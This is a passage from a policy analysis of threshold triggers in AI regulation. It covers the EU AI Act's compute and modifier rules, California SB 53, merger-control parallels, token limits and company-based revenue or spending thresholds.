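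The one-third figure for modifiers is only indicative, so a firm above it could argue that it has not changed the model significantly, but the Act has no procedure for getting a decision on that argument.

### Merger notification is a closer parallel

In merger control, as under the AI Act, crossing a threshold creates a duty. Companies must notify a merger to the European Commission if, broadly, their combined worldwide turnover exceeds EUR 5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover of more than EUR 250 million in the EU. They must also wait for approval before completing the deal. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for skipping either step, even if the deal harms nobody. In 2019 it fined Canon EUR 28 million for partly carrying out its purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business too early, although it had approved the purchase without conditions.

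The International Competition Network, through which competition authorities agree on common standards, recommends that thresholds for mandatory merger notification be clear, use only "objectively quantifiable criteria" and depend on information that the merging companies can readily get. Sales and assets meet this standard, but market share is too subjective and takes too much investigation. The network's *Implementation Handbook* (2006) rejects market-share tests for a similar reason. The network does accept market shares later in the process, when an authority decides how much information to request or whether a deal is lawful.

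By these standards, a developer's own training compute is a fairly good trigger, because it is a quantity and the developer has most of the records. The one-third rule for modifiers also uses a quantity, but another company holds half of the information. "High-impact capabilities" meets neither standard. The ICN also recommends that each threshold specify what to measure, where and over what period, but the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users specifies only where.

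Some countries make merger notification depend on market share anyway. In Spain, companies must notify a merger that gives them at least 30% of a market, unless the target's Spanish turnover is no more than EUR 10 million and the companies' share stays below 50%. Portugal sets the threshold at 50%, or at 30% if at least two of the companies each have more than EUR 5 million of turnover there. In its recommendations on merger control, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024) refers to "the few countries" with such thresholds.

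The UK's share-of-supply test, as Parliament amended it in 2024, covers mergers between companies that together supply or buy at least a quarter of some category of goods or services, if one of them has UK turnover above GBP 10 million. The CMA has wide freedom to choose the category. When Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, which had no UK sales, the CMA counted the companies' UK employees working on haemophilia treatments, a measure few companies could have predicted.

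These systems limit the harm to companies that are uncertain of their market share. Spain exempts most small targets and lets companies ask the authority in advance whether a deal needs notification. In the UK notification is voluntary, so a company that misjudges its share does not break the law by failing to notify. It does risk a CMA investigation, normally within four months of the completed deal becoming public. The AI Act's one-third rule has neither an exemption for small firms nor a procedure for advance rulings.

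Merger control also makes companies wait while an authority decides, which would be harder to copy in AI law. If the AI Act had a similar waiting period, the compute threshold could trigger only a duty to notify, and the heavier duties could apply only to models that the Commission had examined. The Act lets providers release their models without waiting for the Commission, so those duties have to apply straight away. But a waiting period would delay every model above the threshold, including the harmless ones.

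EU merger law limits delays by setting deadlines for the Commission's decisions. The Commission normally has 25 working days for its first review, and if it misses a deadline, the law treats the deal as approved. The AI Act could adopt a deadline for deciding on rebuttals without making providers wait for the decision before releasing a model.

### What the Illumina judgment means for AI thresholds

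The Commission fined Illumina EUR 432 million, a tenth of its annual turnover, for completing its purchase of Grail while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL* explains that the Commission lost the basis for that fine when the Court of Justice held that it had no power to examine the deal.

The Commission had argued that it needed a way to catch harmful deals below the thresholds. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that acted for Illumina, the Court replied that the EU's merger regulation already has a quick procedure for adjusting thresholds that miss such deals. An AI authority could expect the same answer if it stretched a compute threshold to cover a worrying model just below it.

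The judgment is a weaker argument against designation, because the Commission had relied on a referral procedure that did not cover the Grail deal, whereas the AI Act expressly lets it designate models below 10^25 FLOP. But such a power can remove some of the certainty that a clear threshold provides. The law firm Slaughter and May makes this point about merger control, where several EU countries have given their authorities power to call in deals below the thresholds.

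ICN suggests that an authority with such a power should have limited time to use it after a deal, and that companies should be able to notify voluntarily. A time limit would suit AI models poorly, because users may discover a dangerous capability years after release. Voluntary notification would work better, since the provider of a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could ask the Commission whether it intends to designate the model, and plan its release accordingly.

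### Ten devices compared

California law requires part of this comparison. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations.

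These criteria resemble those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. The report warns about laws that leave each company to decide whether it is covered, citing research on a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. The researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were exempt or breaking the law.

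A good trigger has to be one the regulated party can know, match the risk and be hard to manipulate. No method of dealing with a figure that the party cannot observe does well on all three.

| Device | Can the party know where it stands? | Does it track the risk? | How could someone game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the party's own records | Yes | Only as well as the chosen fact | Splitting the work or leaving operations out |
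| Fallback value | Yes, after a search | Poorly, since models differ so much | Claiming ignorance when the fallback is more lenient |
| Grace period | It gets more time to find out | Poorly if the danger is immediate | Replacing a model before its period ends |
| Default of zero | Yes | Poorly | Delaying the event that ends the default |
| Countable substitutes | Often, if test results are public | Well for relative capability, poorly for danger | Testing its own model badly |
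| Disclosure duty on whoever holds the fact | Yes, if the figure is right | As well as the original trigger | Reporting a false figure |
| Knowledge requirement | Yes | Poorly if ignorance is an excuse | Not looking |
| Advance ruling | Yes, after a wait | As well as the original trigger | Leaving facts out of the request |
| Public register | Yes, if it is current | As well as the original trigger | Keeping a model off it |
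| Designation from notice | Yes | Potentially very well, but late | Staying out of sight |

### Replacing the unknown number

The most reliable way to make a trigger observable is to base it on a fact that the party already records, though the party may then try to change what it records. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could avoid oversight if the rules let them leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. The Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments, so a developer has a reason to classify some of its work as failed experiments.

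The default of zero protects new technology licences until sales begin, but it would have the opposite effect under the one-third rule. If the law treated the original model's unknown compute as zero, a third of it would also be zero, and everyone who modified the model would become a provider. A default of zero would be reckless for capability, because a developer could keep its model's score at zero by never testing it. It suits user numbers, because a new model has no users.

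Counting substitutes could help a provider that wants to leave the upper tier. Suppose the Commission let it leave whenever at least five independent companies had released models with higher scores on a named public index. The provider would not need to see its rivals' unreleased models, because any better ones would only strengthen its case. An independent tester could prevent the provider from deliberately scoring low.

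However, the provider's own model is not safe just because five others are more capable. The count would show that the model is behind the frontier, and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the frontier. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

### Supplying the unknown number

A disclosure duty keeps the original trigger and requires the original developer to give the regulated party the missing figure. The developer may be tempted to overstate its compute to please customers, because a modifier could then do more training before becoming a provider. If the true figure is 10^24 FLOP and the developer reports 3 × 10^24, the modifier's apparent threshold rises from 3.3 × 10^23 to 10^24. When reporting to the Commission, the developer may be tempted to understate its compute if its model is near 10^25 FLOP. Requiring it to report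 the same figure to customers and the Commission would make both overstating and understating riskier.

An advance ruling can keep the original developer's compute figure secret. The AI Office can request the figure, compare it with the modifier's, and tell the modifier only whether the modification is above or below the threshold. It would have to refuse hypothetical questions, because a rival could use each one to halve the range of possible figures, narrowing it about a thousandfold after ten questions.

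Rulings also take staff time. The EU stopped taking individual notifications of restrictive agreements in 2004, partly because reviewing them kept the Commission from pursuing serious infringements. The AI Office has too few people to answer thousands of modifiers, so it could reserve rulings for firms that have checked a public register and not found an answer.

A register gives everyone the same information at once. It would be most useful if the law let firms rely on it. A modifier that used a listed figure later found to be wrong could keep its status for that modification, and the Commission could pursue the company that supplied the figure.

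### Softening the consequences of a mistake

A three-year grace period works in competition law because an authority can still withdraw the exemption from a harmful agreement. Three years would outlast the useful life of many models in the AI Act's upper tier, so those models might never be evaluated. The four months that the Digital Services Act gives newly designated platforms would be easier to defend. A longer period would do little harm for lower-tier documents such as a copyright policy.

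A knowledge requirement works best when the trigger is an event. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so the deadline cannot pass before the developer knows about the incident. A knowledge requirement is riskier when the trigger is a lasting status. In discussing model-based triggers, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if regulation applied only once a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

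If the law also penalises companies that should have known, a public register could help to define how much checking they must do. The Commission could state that a company that modifies a model has done enough if it checked the register, wrote to the original developer and kept a record of both.

If duties begin when the authority notifies a company of its designation, the company knows the start date, but this helps it plan only if the authority publishes its criteria. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models in August 2026 on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position learns of the decision only after paying for the training.

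### A rule that a fine-tuner could apply

The best starting point for someone who fine-tunes another company's model is a limit on the number of training tokens. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, it would treat large and small models equally. For a dense model that stays the same size, the one-third rule already amounts to comparing token counts. If the law presumed that the original developer had used one trillion tokens, a firm would become a provider after training on about 333 billion tokens, counting every pass over the data. The firm could check this from its own records, regardless of whether the model had one billion parameters or 70 billion.

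The Commission's fallback makes the firm in the earlier example, which trained on 100 billion tokens, a provider. If a register showed that the original developer had used more than a trillion tokens, the firm could use the real figure and would not be a provider. Finding the figure could then only help the firm, so it would have no reason to avoid looking for it.

The presumption would sometimes be too generous. If the original model had used only 600 billion tokens, a firm could train on more than half that amount without becoming a provider. Legislators would also need separate limits for image models and for methods that change a model's size.

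A token limit would not catch a firm that makes a model dangerous with a small amount of data. A separate duty could apply to anyone who trains a model on any amount of certain material, such as methods for making pathogens more infectious. The firm chose the data and knows why, so this trigger depends on facts the firm already has. The firm could still lie about its purpose, but it could not avoid the duty by declining to test the model.

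### The developer of an open-weight model

For a developer that publishes its model's parameters, timing matters more than access to data. If the Commission designates the model six months after release, the developer can correct its documents and warn users, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Any duty to test for serious danger therefore has to begin before release, and training compute is one of the few figures available then.

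*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly notes that a developer cannot change how it handled training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules apply. Like Röttger and colleagues, the report would rely on the companies that host models for usage figures, but it suggests that these companies publish them regularly. Developers currently disclose little about usage. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 major developers scored an average of 15% for information about how people use their models and with what effects.

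A regulator could designate an open model because of its reach and give the developer duties it can still perform once the model is released, such as publishing warnings and running a channel for incident reports. Requiring the developer to monitor every copy would make little sense.

The developer also should not have to answer for changes it does not know about. SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raised the concern that the original developer would have to publish a new report whenever a stranger modified its model. That reading seems too broad, because the duty falls on a developer that deploys the modified version, and the original developer does not deploy a stranger's version. Still, the blog's proposed one-sentence exclusion for changes by unaffiliated parties would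 have removed the doubt.

### Triggers based on the company

Much of this difficulty disappears if the threshold depends on the company instead of the model. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than USD 500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with USD 300 million in revenue exceeds the limit if its parent company has another USD 400 million. Companies already track revenue in their accounts, and because the law uses the previous year's figure, a developer whose sales pass the limit in June has until January before its status changes. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the limit from USD 100 million to address opponents' concerns.

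Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and use research spending as the trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than USD 1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would rarely need to update the figure.

A company-based law also does not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. It can require the company to report every few months on dangerous capabilities in any of its models. And it can cover risks that come from how the company works rather than from a model's compute, such as poor staff vetting or weak protection of a valuable algorithm.

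However, spending is harder to measure than revenue. Suppose a company spends USD 900 million on general-purpose models, USD 300 million on software that selects advertisements, and USD 150 million on data centres that serve both. The law covers the company if it attributes three-quarters of the shared cost to the general-purpose models, which brings its spending on them to about USD 1.01 billion, but not if it attributes half, which brings the total to USD 975 million. The law would need accounting rules, which could become as detailed as the rules for counting compute.

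A company could also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a partnership in which an independent cloud company pays for the processors.

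The main objection is that a company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. *Out of Control* points out that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a small start-up made it. A start-up can also raise billions from investors before it has any revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with very influential models, and cautions against general measures such as the number of employees. A threshold based on AI spending partly meets this objection because it is specific to the industry, but one set at USD 1 billion could still miss an efficient developer.

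A threshold based on general revenue can also cover too many companies. According to Out of Control, about 9,100 US companies had sales above USD 500 million in 2024, including banks, hospitals and shops. SB 53 avoids most of this by also requiring the company to have trained a frontier model. The blog predicts that such businesses will nearly always license a model from someone else.

Revenue therefore works better as a second condition than as the only one. A small firm that is unsure of its compute can check its accounts and rule out the heaviest duties. The EU could set a similar turnover threshold for modifiers, but it would have to accept that some small firms can make harmful changes.

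### Dangerous models that a knowable trigger misses

A trigger can be easy to observe because it ignores the facts that make a model dangerous. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that its training reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this fixed threshold will miss more such models over time.

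Merger control has the same weakness. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for USD 19 billion in 2014, but WhatsApp had so little turnover that the deal fell below the EU's thresholds. The Commission reviewed the deal at Facebook's request and approved it. The European Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021) says this and similar deals started a debate about whether turnover thresholds were still enough. In 2017, Germany began to also require notification of some deals worth more than EUR 400 million. Companies know the price of their own deal, so this closed part of the gap without making the rules harder to apply.

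AI legislators could likewise combine several observable numbers, so that a developer below the compute threshold might still have to notify because of its research budget. This would cover a well-funded company that has found a more efficient way to train, though not a university group with a small but dangerous biology model.

A trigger that refers directly to danger would cover that group on paper. How much it achieved would depend on whether the group realised this and acted on it:

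protection = share of dangerous models covered × share of their providers that comply.

Suppose a compute threshold covers 70% of dangerous models and 90% of their providers comply, so it protects against 63% of dangerous models. A capability test covers 95%, but only 60% of the providers recognise that it applies and comply, so it protects against 57%. If better guidance raised that 60% to 70%, the capability test would protect against about 67% and be the better choice. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the case for knowable triggers depends on how many providers would misjudge a vaguer one.

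A law can also combine the two kinds of trigger, as the EU's does, by imposing duties automatically above an observable number and letting a regulator designate other models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU's law covers more models than any current US state law, partly because the Commission can designate smaller ones. California has so far left such models uncovered, though its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

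Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If such models became common, they would expect society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Designation can deal with a few such models, but only if the authority has people who test models that nobody has notified it about.
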